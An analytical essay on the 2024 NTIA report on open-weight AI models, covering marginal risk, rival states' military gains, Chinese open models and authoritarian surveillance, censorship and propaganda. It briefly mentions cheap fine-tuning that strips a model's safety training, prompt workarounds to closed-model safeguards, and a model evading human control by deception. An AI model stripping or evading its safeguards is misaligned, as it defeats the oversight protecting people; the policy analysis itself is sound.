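# What the 2024 NTIA report on open-weight AI models and its public comments said about authoritarian misuse

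## What NTIA was asked and how it defined risk

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, told President Biden that there was not enough evidence to show either that the government should restrict AI models whose weights anyone can download or that it never should. NTIA recommended that the government not restrict these models for now, but monitor them closely enough to act if the risks grew.

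Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and let people use the model only through a website or an API (a programming interface). Other developers, such as Meta and Mistral, have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) weighed the benefits and risks of releasing weights this way. Some of the risks involve foreign adversaries and authoritarian governments, which can download a model as easily as anyone else. How far NTIA could take those risks into account depended heavily on the questions it had to answer and on its decision about which risks to count.

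### The assignment

Biden (2023), in *Executive Order 14110*, set the task on 30 October. Section 4.6 gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, 270 days to gather public input and report back with recommendations. Biden listed three topics for the consultation:

- the risk that people fine-tune open-weight models (train them further on new data) or remove their safeguards
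- the benefits to innovation and research, including research into safety
- the voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms that might manage both

That list includes neither foreign governments nor human rights. Section 4.8, in which Biden ordered a separate National Security Memorandum, addresses adversaries' use of AI as a danger to the United States and its allies. Neither section mentions a government using AI against its own citizens. The assignment therefore did not clearly cover authoritarian misuse (a government's use of AI to watch, censor or repress its own people, or to spread propaganda at home or abroad), but NTIA was free to address it.

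Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, opened the consultation on 13 December 2023 at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group in Washington. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models* (Davidson, 2023), he repeated a venture capitalist's remark that you don't open-source the Manhattan Project. He said this might be extreme, and countered it with the worry that a few companies would control the most important models. He did not mention hostile governments.

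The written Request for Comment appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February, with a deadline of 27 March. NTIA put nine numbered questions, most of them in several parts. These are the parts that bear on foreign governments, national security or human rights, slightly condensed:

- 2(d): Are there "novel ways that state or non-state actors could use" open weights to create or worsen security risks, including threats to infrastructure, public health, human and civil rights, democracy, defense and the economy? How do these risks compare with those of closed models, and with those of other software and information resources?
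- 2(e): What risks could result from differences in access between jurisdictions?
- 3(d), among the questions on benefits: How can the spread of open-weight models support US national security? How could it interfere with, or further, human rights "within and outside of the United States"?
- 7(g): What should the United States prioritise in working with other countries, and which countries matter most?
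- 7(j): Are there particular people or entities who should or should not have access to open-weight models?

This is much wider than the President's list, but no question names a country or mentions surveillance, censorship or propaganda. Commenters who wanted to write about those topics had to do so under "human and civil rights" or "democracy". NTIA does mention authoritarian regimes in the background section, but as part of an argument for openness, writing that open models give individuals and civil society groups tools to resist them.

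Six days before the deadline, Davidson spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a security think tank. In the speech, *National Security and Open Weight Models* (Davidson, 2024), he asked how "foreign adversaries" might use open-weight models to worsen security risks, and how those risks compared with the risks of closed models. He presented this as a point from the Request, which used the vaguer phrase "state or non-state actors".

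The two talks were presumably the two public events that NTIA (2024) later credited alongside 332 written comments. NTIA released the report on 30 July and wrote in it that the findings rested largely on public feedback. Such a report will tend to be strongest where the questions were specific, and NTIA had been much more specific about comparing open weights with closed models and other software than about what a repressive government might do with open weights.

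### What changes when a developer releases the weights

NTIA's account of the risks starts with the control a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. Users can then change the model. Fine-tuning takes far less money, skill and computing power than training from scratch, and it can remove safeguards as well as add a language. NTIA cited researchers who removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 without hurting its performance. Anyone who does this can share the altered model. People also get around the safeguards of closed models, with cleverly written prompts or by fine-tuning through an API, but a closed model's developer can filter inputs and block offending users.

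The developer also loses the ability to recall the model or monitor its use. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take down the weights, but copies people have already downloaded keep circulating. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Restrictions on who may have a model are also hard to enforce. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gives the example of Meta's first LLaMA model, whose weights leaked online in March 2023.

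Finally, users can run the model on their own machines. A hospital can then use it without sending patient records to an outside company, and a security service can keep its watch lists private in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues note that a company that hosts models for others can at least tell which models its customers run, so developers may be able to arrange some monitoring there. That does not help with a government that has its own data centre. They also mention expertise and the cost of computing as practical barriers that remain after release, but a well-funded state can overcome both more easily than most other misusers.

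### Which models count

NTIA's remit covered only "dual-use foundation models". Biden defined these as AI models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. Such a model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. The order has three examples:

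- making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws
- evading human control by deception

A model qualifies even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

The examples are not exhaustive, but they show what the drafters had in mind. A model that excelled at sorting dissidents' posts but was useless for weapons or hacking would meet the definition only if repression in another country counted as a serious risk to "security".

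The size requirement causes a more practical problem. NTIA treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside its scope, but acknowledged that many highly capable open-weight models are smaller than that. It added that parameter counts may not track performance, and that better designs and training methods let newer small models match older large ones. At the time, no open-weight text-to-image model had passed 10 billion parameters, so the models relevant to fabricating propaganda images were formally out of scope, and NTIA had to extrapolate from them in its chapter on harms to society. NTIA cited these limits as one reason for recommending monitoring.

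### The marginal-risk test

The central idea in the report is marginal risk: the risk that open weights add to what the world faces anyway. NTIA's stated purpose was to avoid putting stricter rules on open-weight models than on alternatives with a similar balance of risk and benefit. A risk, or a benefit, counts as marginal if it meets three conditions:

1. It is larger for dual-use foundation models with open weights than for the same kind of model with closed weights.
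2. It is larger than the corresponding risk or benefit from technologies other than AI, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already public.

The third condition is there because nobody can recall a model once its weights are released, so a restriction works best on weights that are not yet out. NTIA said this condition matters most when the proposed policy is a restriction, and less for other measures. The agency also warned against reading the test as permission to release an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist.

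The second condition treats small open-weight models as part of the existing baseline, though people can download and alter them as freely as large ones. As small models improve, less of the risk from large ones counts as marginal, even if the total danger from open weights is rising.

#### An illustration: the censorship office

This example and its figures are imaginary. A government office removes forbidden posts from social media using keyword filters and a language model from a domestic company. A foreign developer then releases an open-weight model, which the office downloads and fine-tunes on its archive of deleted posts. The fine-tuned model catches 88 of every 100 posts the office wants removed.

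| Condition | What the office would use instead | Posts caught per 100 | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed models | The domestic model | 80 | 8 |
| 2. Other technologies | Keyword filters | 40 | 48 |
| 2. Smaller models | A fine-tuned small model | 75 | 13 |
| 3. Weights already public | Last year's open-weight model | 85 | 3 |

On the first condition, even if the office could also have rented a foreign closed model, it would have had to send its lists of banned topics abroad, and the developer could have noticed and cut it off. The realistic alternative is therefore the domestic model, which the state can use although it is closed to the public, so the gain from open weights is only 8. Without the domestic model, the office would fall back on its keyword filters, and the gain would rise to 48. By this measure, open weights add most in repressive states that have little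 AI of their own.

The second condition is easy to meet against keyword filters, which miss puns and euphemisms, but harder against a small model that the office has trained on the same archive.

Under the third condition, the new release lets the office catch three more posts. An official deciding whether to block it would weigh those three posts against everything else the model is good for, and would probably allow it. As a single decision, that seems right to critics and supporters alike, since the office keeps last year's model whatever Washington does. But if five releases in a row each add three posts, the office ends up catching fifteen more, even though no single release was worth stopping.

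NTIA also noted that most research examines models that have already been released, so evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after that model is public.

### Where the test came from and who backed it

The idea of marginal risk comes from Kapoor and colleagues, whose paper appeared the day after the Request for Comment. They define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or pre-existing technologies. NTIA's third condition goes further than this, although the paper allows for "other relevant reference points". Their procedure has six steps: identify the threat, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily defences could adapt, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

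"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its framework for assessing marginal risk to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse: biological weapons, cyberattacks, voice-cloning scams, targeted phishing, disinformation, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It found six of the seven analyses incomplete, but stressed that this did not make them wrong. Its own two preliminary assessments rated the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for non-consensual intimate images.

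Disinformation is the only one of the seven risks that overlaps with authoritarian misuse. State surveillance and censorship are missing, and the framework's steps on defences would fit them badly. Those defences include spam filters and laws that punish offenders. When the offender is the government, it writes the laws and runs the police, so citizens must defend themselves with whatever help they get from abroad. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits: the framework has no way to weigh risks against benefits, and it does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

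Several of them also took the idea directly to NTIA. In a comment published by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), 21 signatories urged the agency to put marginal risk at the front of its report. They added that the evidence was too limited for a decisive recommendation, and NTIA reached a similar conclusion.

NTIA wrote that commenters "generally agreed" with the approach, and in a note it quoted seventeen of them:

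- companies: Meta, Microsoft, GitHub, Databricks and Holistic AI
- trade and industry groups: the Consumer Technology Association, BSA, the US Chamber of Commerce and the AI Healthcare Working Group
- non-profits: Mozilla, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Public Knowledge, the Open Technology Institute and Partnership on AI
- researchers: the Stanford signatories, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the AI Policy and Governance Working Group

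The agreement is less independent than this broad range of interests suggests. The original paper's 25 authors include people from Meta, GitHub, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, writing in their own names. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group (2024) took its definition directly from the paper and asked NTIA to apply it to the whole range of partly open releases. None of the seventeen quoted passages mentions a foreign government.

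The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, argued with future systems in mind that developers should release weights only if they can be confident of causing no significant harm. Under this rule, developers would withhold weights when they were uncertain about the harm, whereas NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before any restriction. The difference matters a great deal when risk is hard to measure. In Axios' *NTIA head weighs in on the open source debate* (2024), an interview from the day the report came out, Davidson said the government could not yet measure the marginal risk of open systems very precisely.

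## Military, intelligence and technological gains for rival states

NTIA found marginal risk hard to measure in general, and it had especially little evidence about foreign governments, which do not report how they use the models they download. The report's *Geopolitical Considerations* chapter still gives a fairly detailed account of how "countries of concern", rival states whose access to advanced AI the United States tries to limit, could gain from American open weights. The chapter mentions China only in its notes, though much of the argument is plainly about China.

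### How a rival state would gain

NTIA began from the premise that many American open-weight models were more advanced than most closed models from other nations, including countries of concern. From there the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers in a country of concern download an American model instead of paying to train one. Companies can spend the savings on products and marketing, and governments can spend theirs on training people or on other technologies.
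2. The developers study the model's architecture and training techniques, which helps them build their own models later.
3. They run the model out of the developer's sight, even where network connections are poor.
4. They adapt it for military and intelligence work. NTIA's examples include target recognition, signal detection, combat simulation and drone swarms.
5. They can have capable AI with fewer advanced chips, which weakens US controls on exporting those chips.

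Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, provided the evidence for the second step. He wrote in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) that leading Chinese labs had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own models to a similar level. But he also thought that knowledge of the architecture and training process could matter for longer than the weights. Meta had described Llama 2 in a research paper, so Chinese labs could have learned a good deal from the paper even if Meta had kept the weights private.

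Withers added, about the fourth step, that a state may have data nobody else has. NTIA left this point out of the chapter. Models were still poor at sophisticated hacking, partly because little of the relevant material, such as working exploits, was public. An intelligence agency with its own stock of exploits could fine-tune a downloaded model on them. If so, tests of a model as released will understate what it can do for a well-equipped state.

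### The chip controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to slow its rivals' development of military AI. According to Withers, the Commerce Department cited dual-use foundation models when it updated the controls in 2023. Withers argued that open weights "effectively circumvent" the controls, because Chinese labs can download models they may be unable to train themselves. NTIA said only that open weights could let rivals avoid the controls.

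Suppose, for example, that a developer trains a model on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a military laboratory then fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens of its own. Each token takes about the same computation in both cases, so the laboratory needs about 1/20,000 of the computation the developer used. If fine-tuning takes the laboratory's chips one day, the original training would have taken them about 55 years.

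The laboratory still needs chips to run the model, however. A few machines may be enough to serve a hundred analysts, but an agency that wants to process every message it intercepts needs far more. Open weights therefore help states avoid the controls on training much more than those on large-scale use. NTIA did not make this distinction, which matters particularly for intelligence work.

### An "unknown" risk, and the hackers OpenAI caught

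NTIA concluded that the marginal risk to military and intelligence research was "unknown", as was how much American open models helped countries of concern develop AI. It added that the value of these models, compared with a country's own research, depends on the country. That seems right, since a state with strong AI labs needs other countries' models less. But NTIA did not say which countries stood to gain most.

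OpenAI, whose leading models are closed, told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks (OpenAI, 2024). It wrote that it could not have done this if the weights had been public. The Transformative Futures Institute made the same argument for API access in general, in a passage NTIA quoted.

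NTIA replied that these hackers had used closed models, which suggested that adversaries might do so even when open ones were available. This is true, but it is weak evidence about the risk from open weights. OpenAI could only catch hackers who used its own service, and others may have been using downloaded models at the same time. The hackers may also have chosen GPT-4 because it was better than anything they could download, a reason that gets weaker as open-weight models improve. NTIA's reply also does not address OpenAI's main point, which was that it could cut the hackers off once it had found them.

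OpenAI expected these capabilities to spread widely eventually, and did not claim that closed models would keep them from rival states forever. It recommended using the time before then to prepare, for instance by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models for their defence. The research organisation RAND, which NTIA also quoted, advised coordinating with foreign partners and said that anyone trying to control open models should consider which foreign actors could build equally capable ones.

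### Openness as a way to compete with China

Several commenters saw competition with China as a reason to keep models open. When NTIA asked which risks were most severe, Meta (2024) answered that the worst would be for the United States to restrict open models while other countries kept investing in them. Meta warned that foreign developers would fill the gap, and the whole world might come to build on models subject to the laws of governments hostile to the United States. It compared this to 5G, saying that unclear US rules had discouraged American companies from standards work involving Huawei and so helped Huawei dominate.

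Meta wanted developers to build on Llama, but it did offer some evidence that foreign competition was real. It noted that Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba in China, and a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates, had claimed results that rivalled leading American models. The closer foreign models are to American ones in performance, the less rival states gain from American weights, and the more easily foreign developers can take over American customers if Washington imposes restrictions.

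OTI (2024), the Open Technology Institute at the think tank New America, expected openness to bring democracies together and isolate China and Russia, whose governments need tight control over AI. It also doubted that China would want American open models, because Beijing would fear hidden security flaws, would not have the control it wanted, and could train its own models. OTI was right that China could train its own models, but the idea that China would shun openness was already doubtful. Meta mentioned in a footnote that releasing AI on open-source terms was a stated aim of China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

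The Center for Data Innovation (2024) warned more generally that restrictions would reduce competitiveness. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in a 2024 letter that SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, would weaken America's position as the global leader in technology. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the firm's comment to NTIA cautioned against general claims about the risks of open models, especially from AI companies that want protection from competitors.

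NTIA accepted much of this reasoning. It wrote that if good American models were free to download, other countries might not build their own, and a global ecosystem would form around American technology. This would help the United States set norms for AI. Openness could also strengthen ties with allies and partners that support open models, including South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland. The United States and these partners could together promote open models in developing countries, which might then use fewer models from countries of concern. American open models could also steer AI towards democratic values, though NTIA warned that it was "not a given" that applications built on them would preserve those values. The warning is justified, because anyone who can fine-tune a model can also train it to serve different values.

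NTIA offers very little evidence for these benefits. Its discussion of them has one note, which cites RAND and a health-technology group on international coordination. It gives no figures on how many foreign developers used American models, and no example of a country that changed its AI rules because it had adopted an American model. NTIA could have called the marginal benefit unknown, as it did the marginal risk.

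Withers was more sceptical, arguing that open weights do not favour the United States over its rivals because everyone can use them, and that countries with weaker models gain more from them than the leader does. But Withers also thought rivals might come to rely on American models and neglect their own research. A possible strategy was to encourage the release of models about as good as China's or slightly better while withholding the most advanced ones, though this would work only while the United States was ahead.

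### Llama in Chinese military research

On 1 November 2024, three months after NTIA's report, Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) described a paper from that June by six researchers at three Chinese institutions. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had adapted the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 into a military intelligence tool named ChatBIT. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* pointed out that Meta's licence forbade military use.

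The case confirms that military researchers in a country of concern could download an American model and fine-tune it, and that the developer had no effective way to stop them. It also counts against OTI's prediction that China would be wary of American models, at least for these researchers. It does not show how much they gained. Llama 2 was almost a year old when they published, and Alibaba had already released open models. If one of those would have worked about as well, the marginal risk was small. A research paper also does not show that the PLA uses such a system in operations.

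Meta responded to the wider issue in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), published that November. It offered Llama to US national security agencies and presented this as a way to establish American open-source standards. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, observed that the US Department of Defense was exploring similar uses of open models to China's. This supports Withers' point that open weights do not favour one side, although the American military could also have bought access to closed models.

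### Chinese open-weight models take the lead

By 2026 NTIA's premise about American open models no longer held. In April, two House committees began investigating American companies that used Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had released its Composer 2 model and only later disclosed that it had built it on Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Airbnb, whose chief executive had called Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap", was using that model for customer service.

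On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They wrote that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. Companies chose them because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. The chairmen found that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance.

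The chairmen also described a deliberate Chinese strategy. China's State Council had called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy had written about using cheap exports to create lasting dependence. State funds and subsidised computing helped Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. This claim is harder to accept than the chairmen's finding about why American companies use the models, because the chairmen are committed critics of Beijing and a government can subsidise an industry without planning to make its customers dependent. The finding about American companies fits the companies' own commercial reasons.

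The report's most serious example concerns hacking. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies can export to it. The chairmen concluded that one could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in critical areas. In their example the gap was still about five months, so the bigger change is how much damage a model that far behind can do.

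### What this does to the 2024 argument

The risk that NTIA described is now smaller in the case of China. Chinese developers have little reason to download an American open-weight model if their own are better, and other countries of concern can download the Chinese models instead. A ban on releasing American weights would not have removed the danger from Zhipu's model or affected the Chinese hacking tool, running on a DeepSeek model, that the House Homeland Security Committee says an attacker used against South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026.

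The argument about chip controls has also lost some of its force because rivals have other ways to get around them, such as distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect outputs from leading American models. It also reports that in July the director of the White House science office said Moonshot may have run a covert platform for this. Distillation works through an API, so keeping weights private does not prevent it, but the developer can still try to detect the accounts and close them.

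Releasing American weights may still have done harm. Chinese labs learned from Llama's design when they were further behind, and some of their present strength may come from that. It is hard to say how much, because they also had their own researchers, state money and published papers. If an American company released the weights of a model well ahead of China's, China would again gain in the ways NTIA described.

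NTIA was right that good, free models attract developers around the world, but Chinese companies now get much of the benefit. NTIA had hoped that developing countries would use fewer models from countries of concern, but American companies are now adopting them. This makes Meta's warning about dependence on foreign models look more serious. Meta had expected restrictive American policy to cause that dependence, but American developers lost their lead in open weights without a federal ban on releasing them. Withers had a better explanation in 2024: training costs were rising, and giving weights away made them harder to recover. Mistral had already kept the weights of its new flagship model private.

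The danger of this dependence is debatable. The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. They note that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. But a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, because released weights cannot be recalled. NTIA treated this as a risk, but here it protects the user. The company would still be exposed to hidden flaws in the model, and could fall behind if the next version is unavailable.

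Congress has turned to helping American open models compete. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September on legislation to promote their use and publicise the risks of Chinese models. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairmen's twelve recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban would restrict who may use certain open weights in the United States, whereas in 2024 NTIA considered restricting American developers' release of open weights.

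## Surveillance, censorship and propaganda

A government that downloads a model can also use it against ordinary people. It can use the model to read posts and messages and flag people for closer scrutiny, to decide what to censor, and to write propaganda for its own citizens or those of other countries. NTIA spent about two pages of its report on disinformation and political deepfakes, mostly as a danger to democracies, and wrote almost nothing about surveillance or censorship.

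### The gap in the report

NTIA did not analyse how governments might use open-weight models to watch or censor their own citizens. It came closest in one sentence at the end of its recommendations, which urged the United States to work with allies so that these models support democratic representation and freedom "rather than autocracy and oppression". NTIA did not specify which oppressive uses it meant or what the allies could do about them.

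NTIA's list of military and intelligence applications includes data processing and signal detection, which a secret police force could use at home, but NTIA considered only the threat to the United States. It also warned of a "splinter-net", in which some countries ban open models and others allow them. A country with a ban would have to stop its citizens from reaching foreign websites that host the models. NTIA discussed this only as a way the internet might fragment, but it would also censor those citizens, while their government could go on using the models itself.

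On harassment, NTIA warned that fake sexual images can discredit women leaders, journalists and human rights defenders. It cited a State Department report on gendered disinformation by "foreign malign actors", but did not discuss states as the source of such images. On discrimination, it noted that someone could build an open model into a system that affects people's rights, with little oversight and no means of monitoring the results. Federal civil rights law, which NTIA said companies using such models must still obey, does not help someone whom a foreign police force has put on a watch list.

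This gap exists partly because the President's assignment did not mention repression. The marginal-risk test may explain more. To apply it, NTIA would have needed to know what open weights add to a censor's existing tools, which few people outside a censorship office can find out.

The gap matters because conclusions about propaganda, which needs an audience, do not carry over to surveillance and censorship, which need staff to read what people write. To take invented figures, suppose that a city's residents publish 2 million posts a day and a police reader gets through 1,000. Reading everything would take 2,000 staff, but if a model could clear 95 per cent of the posts as harmless, 100 people could read the rest. Automated text analysis could therefore change surveillance even if automated text generation changed propaganda very little.

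### The argument over disinformation

NTIA drew its main case for concern from *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), by Josh Goldstein and colleagues. They expected language models to make propaganda campaigns cheaper, larger and better written, and to attract more political actors to run them. They also expected new methods, such as propaganda tailored to particular readers, and worried that foreign campaigns would become more culturally and linguistically skilled. NTIA added that a country of concern could use American open-weight models to develop more sophisticated campaigns.

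There was already experimental evidence that AI-written propaganda could persuade people. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), which NTIA cited without describing the results, Goldstein and other colleagues showed Americans either real propaganda articles from covert foreign campaigns or articles that OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote about the same claims. About 24 per cent of people who read no article agreed with the claims, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the real propaganda and 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. But GPT-3 was a closed model, so the experiment provides little evidence about the risk that open weights add. The researchers also gave the articles directly to their subjects, which a real propagandist cannot do.

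Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan centred their argument on this difficulty in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023). They held that disinformation campaigns are limited by how hard it is to get past platforms' defences and reach people who might believe the material, not by the cost of producing it. NTIA cited two further reasons for doubt. Some researchers argued that misinformation mostly reaches people who go looking for it, and others, at the Carnegie Endowment, thought that generative AI might also help those who fight disinformation.

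Distribution costs can limit how much a propaganda campaign gains from a free model. Suppose a campaign spends 20 per cent of its budget on writing and 80 per cent on fake accounts and promotion, and that each post needs the same amount of both. If the model makes writing free, the campaign can produce only 25 per cent more posts on the same budget.

The gain is larger if the campaign's staff write the target country's language badly, because the model then makes every post better as well as cheaper. The argument also works less well for propaganda at home, where distribution is not much of a bottleneck. An authoritarian government may own the television channels, and it can order platforms to promote its posts and delete the replies. But such a government can usually afford human writers, and its propaganda may already reach everyone it is going to persuade.

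NTIA concluded that assessments were "mixed" on whether open models, at their current level, posed risks distinct from those of closed ones. That was a fair summary of the evidence in 2024, but much of the disagreement it described was about whether AI helps propagandists at all. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument applies equally to closed models. The particular advantage of open weights is that no developer can cut off the user, whereas OpenAI could cut off the state-linked hackers it caught using its models. That advantage matters to a propagandist only if closed developers are good at catching propagandists.

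NTIA also relayed a concern from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, that developers would later train new models on disinformation produced by older ones. This could prolong the effect of a campaign that had few human readers, because the new models might repeat its claims to their users.

### Political deepfakes

NTIA wrote that malicious actors' ability to make deepfakes (fabricated video, images or audio of real people) with open models "has introduced marginal risk to the integrity of democratic processes". It also found that current open-weight dual-use models might not make the problem substantially worse, since people could already make deepfakes with closed models. The two statements are compatible because the second covers only dual-use models, and most open models capable of political deepfakes were too small to meet the official definition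 of that term.

Its examples give only limited support for a risk specific to open weights:

- In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake President Biden discouraged them from voting in the primary. Whoever made the recording used a closed voice-cloning model.
- In India, campaigners for Prime Minister Modi and other politicians used open models to make videos that addressed voters by name. Some accounts after the election said that the feared confusion had not come about, and that the technology had helped politicians speak to voters in the country's 22 official languages.
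- In 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's President Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. NTIA did not identify the model behind it.

The Zelensky video is the only one of these that resembles propaganda by a hostile state. NTIA also described the "liar's dividend," in which people who know that deepfakes exist may disbelieve genuine recordings. NTIA was concerned about confused voters, but a government accused of beating protesters could also benefit by calling the footage fake, without using any model, open or closed.

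### What commenters said about rights

None of the passages NTIA quoted from the comments is about a government using an open model to repress its own people. Access Now, an international digital rights group, warned that "nefarious actors" could remove a model's safety features and produce disinformation and abusive language at scale. NTIA used this as evidence about disinformation. It also quoted arguments from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, about competition, marginal risk and free speech.

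The civil rights groups concentrated on the United States. In a joint comment, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for American Progress and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights cited biased hiring tools and mortgage algorithms (ACLU, 2024). They also said that facial recognition already affected civil rights. Facial recognition is a surveillance technology, but NTIA quoted the remark in its discussion of discrimination.

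Other groups saw restrictions on open models as the greater threat to freedom. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) warned that broad regulation based on speculative risks could undermine democratic values. It argued that if a few closed models dominated, a handful of companies would decide "what knowledge and expression is allowed" and gain undue power over politics and culture. It compared open models to decentralised social networks, where communities can set their own rules. It also argued that the First Amendment might limit what the government could do about published weights.

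Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America’s Open Technology Institute*, linked open software to open societies. They drew on a 1999 article by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who had argued for keeping part of the internet as a commons that no company or government owns. They added that the two kinds of openness are not the same. This is right, since an authoritarian state can run open software. They also wanted anyone who warned about risks to name specific, measurable harms, because otherwise talk of safety could become a "bogeyman" that frightened legislators. This is a reasonable demand to make of companies, but it is harder to meet for repression, because the government responsible is likely to hide the evidence.

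A joint letter to the Commerce Department, which the Open Source Initiative (2024) also posted, pointed out that the US government itself funds open-source software to protect human rights. According to the Open Source Initiative, Mozilla and CDT drafted the letter. Its 47 signatories included Trivedi and Meysenburg's institute.

The case that open models help people resist repression is stronger than the comments NTIA quoted suggest. NTIA made this case briefly in its Request for Comment but did not develop it in the report. CDT observed that some models, such as Mistral 7B, were small enough to run on a laptop or even a phone. NTIA quoted this as a point about competition between cloud companies, but it is also the practical basis for the case about repression, because a journalist could use such a model to translate and search leaked documents without sending them to a company that a government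 could pressure.

Police can still seize the journalist's laptop, and the government can download the same model and run it on far more machines. But the journalist needs privacy on a small scale, which a local model provides, unlike a closed one. The government needs to process a great deal of text, and may already have a domestic model that does this. In China, then, open weights may add more to dissidents' capabilities than to the state's. In a repressive country with no AI industry, they could add a great deal to both.

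Reactions to the finished report did not focus on repression either. In the Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), published the same day as the report, Trivedi welcomed its attention to public safety, American geopolitical interests and competition. Writing for the ACLU in *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, Venzke (2024) said Biden's order had adopted something like AI executives' doomsday scenarios, despite complaints that these distracted from more pressing harms. The order's examples of weapons, hacking and loss of human control support this description.

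### Surveillance and censorship tools

Better evidence about surveillance appeared in February 2025, when OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, whose users were writing sales pitches and debugging code for a surveillance tool. According to the pitches, the tool collected posts from platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram, looked for calls to protest about human rights in China, and sent reports to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI thought the tool itself ran on a version of Meta's Llama.

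If OpenAI was right, the developers used a closed model for help with programming and an open one for the surveillance. OpenAI ended the programming help by banning the accounts, but neither it nor Meta could switch off the copy of Llama. However, sales pitches are poor evidence of how well a product works or who bought it. Openness probably mattered a good deal to this tool, but the developers did not need an American model, because Alibaba and DeepSeek had by then released capable open-weight models of their own.

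Officials and contractors also try closed models. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would use police records and travel data to warn of the movements of Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority whom the Chinese state has detained in large numbers. This supports NTIA's remark that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. Closed models are risky for them, however, because the provider can read their requests and publish them, as OpenAI did in this case.

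The most detailed evidence on censorship is a leaked dataset that Charles Rollet described in TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (March 2025). A security researcher found the dataset on an unprotected server. It held 133,000 examples of content for a language model to check for sensitive subjects, including corruption, labour disputes, military matters and Taiwan. One example was an old idiom about power, "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter". A language model might recognise criticism phrased this way, while a keyword filter would probably miss it.

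The dataset suggests that language models add something to older censorship technology, but it does not show what open weights add, because Rollet could not establish which model the system used or who had built it. Several Chinese models would have worked, and a censor in China could have used a closed one without worrying that the company behind it would object.

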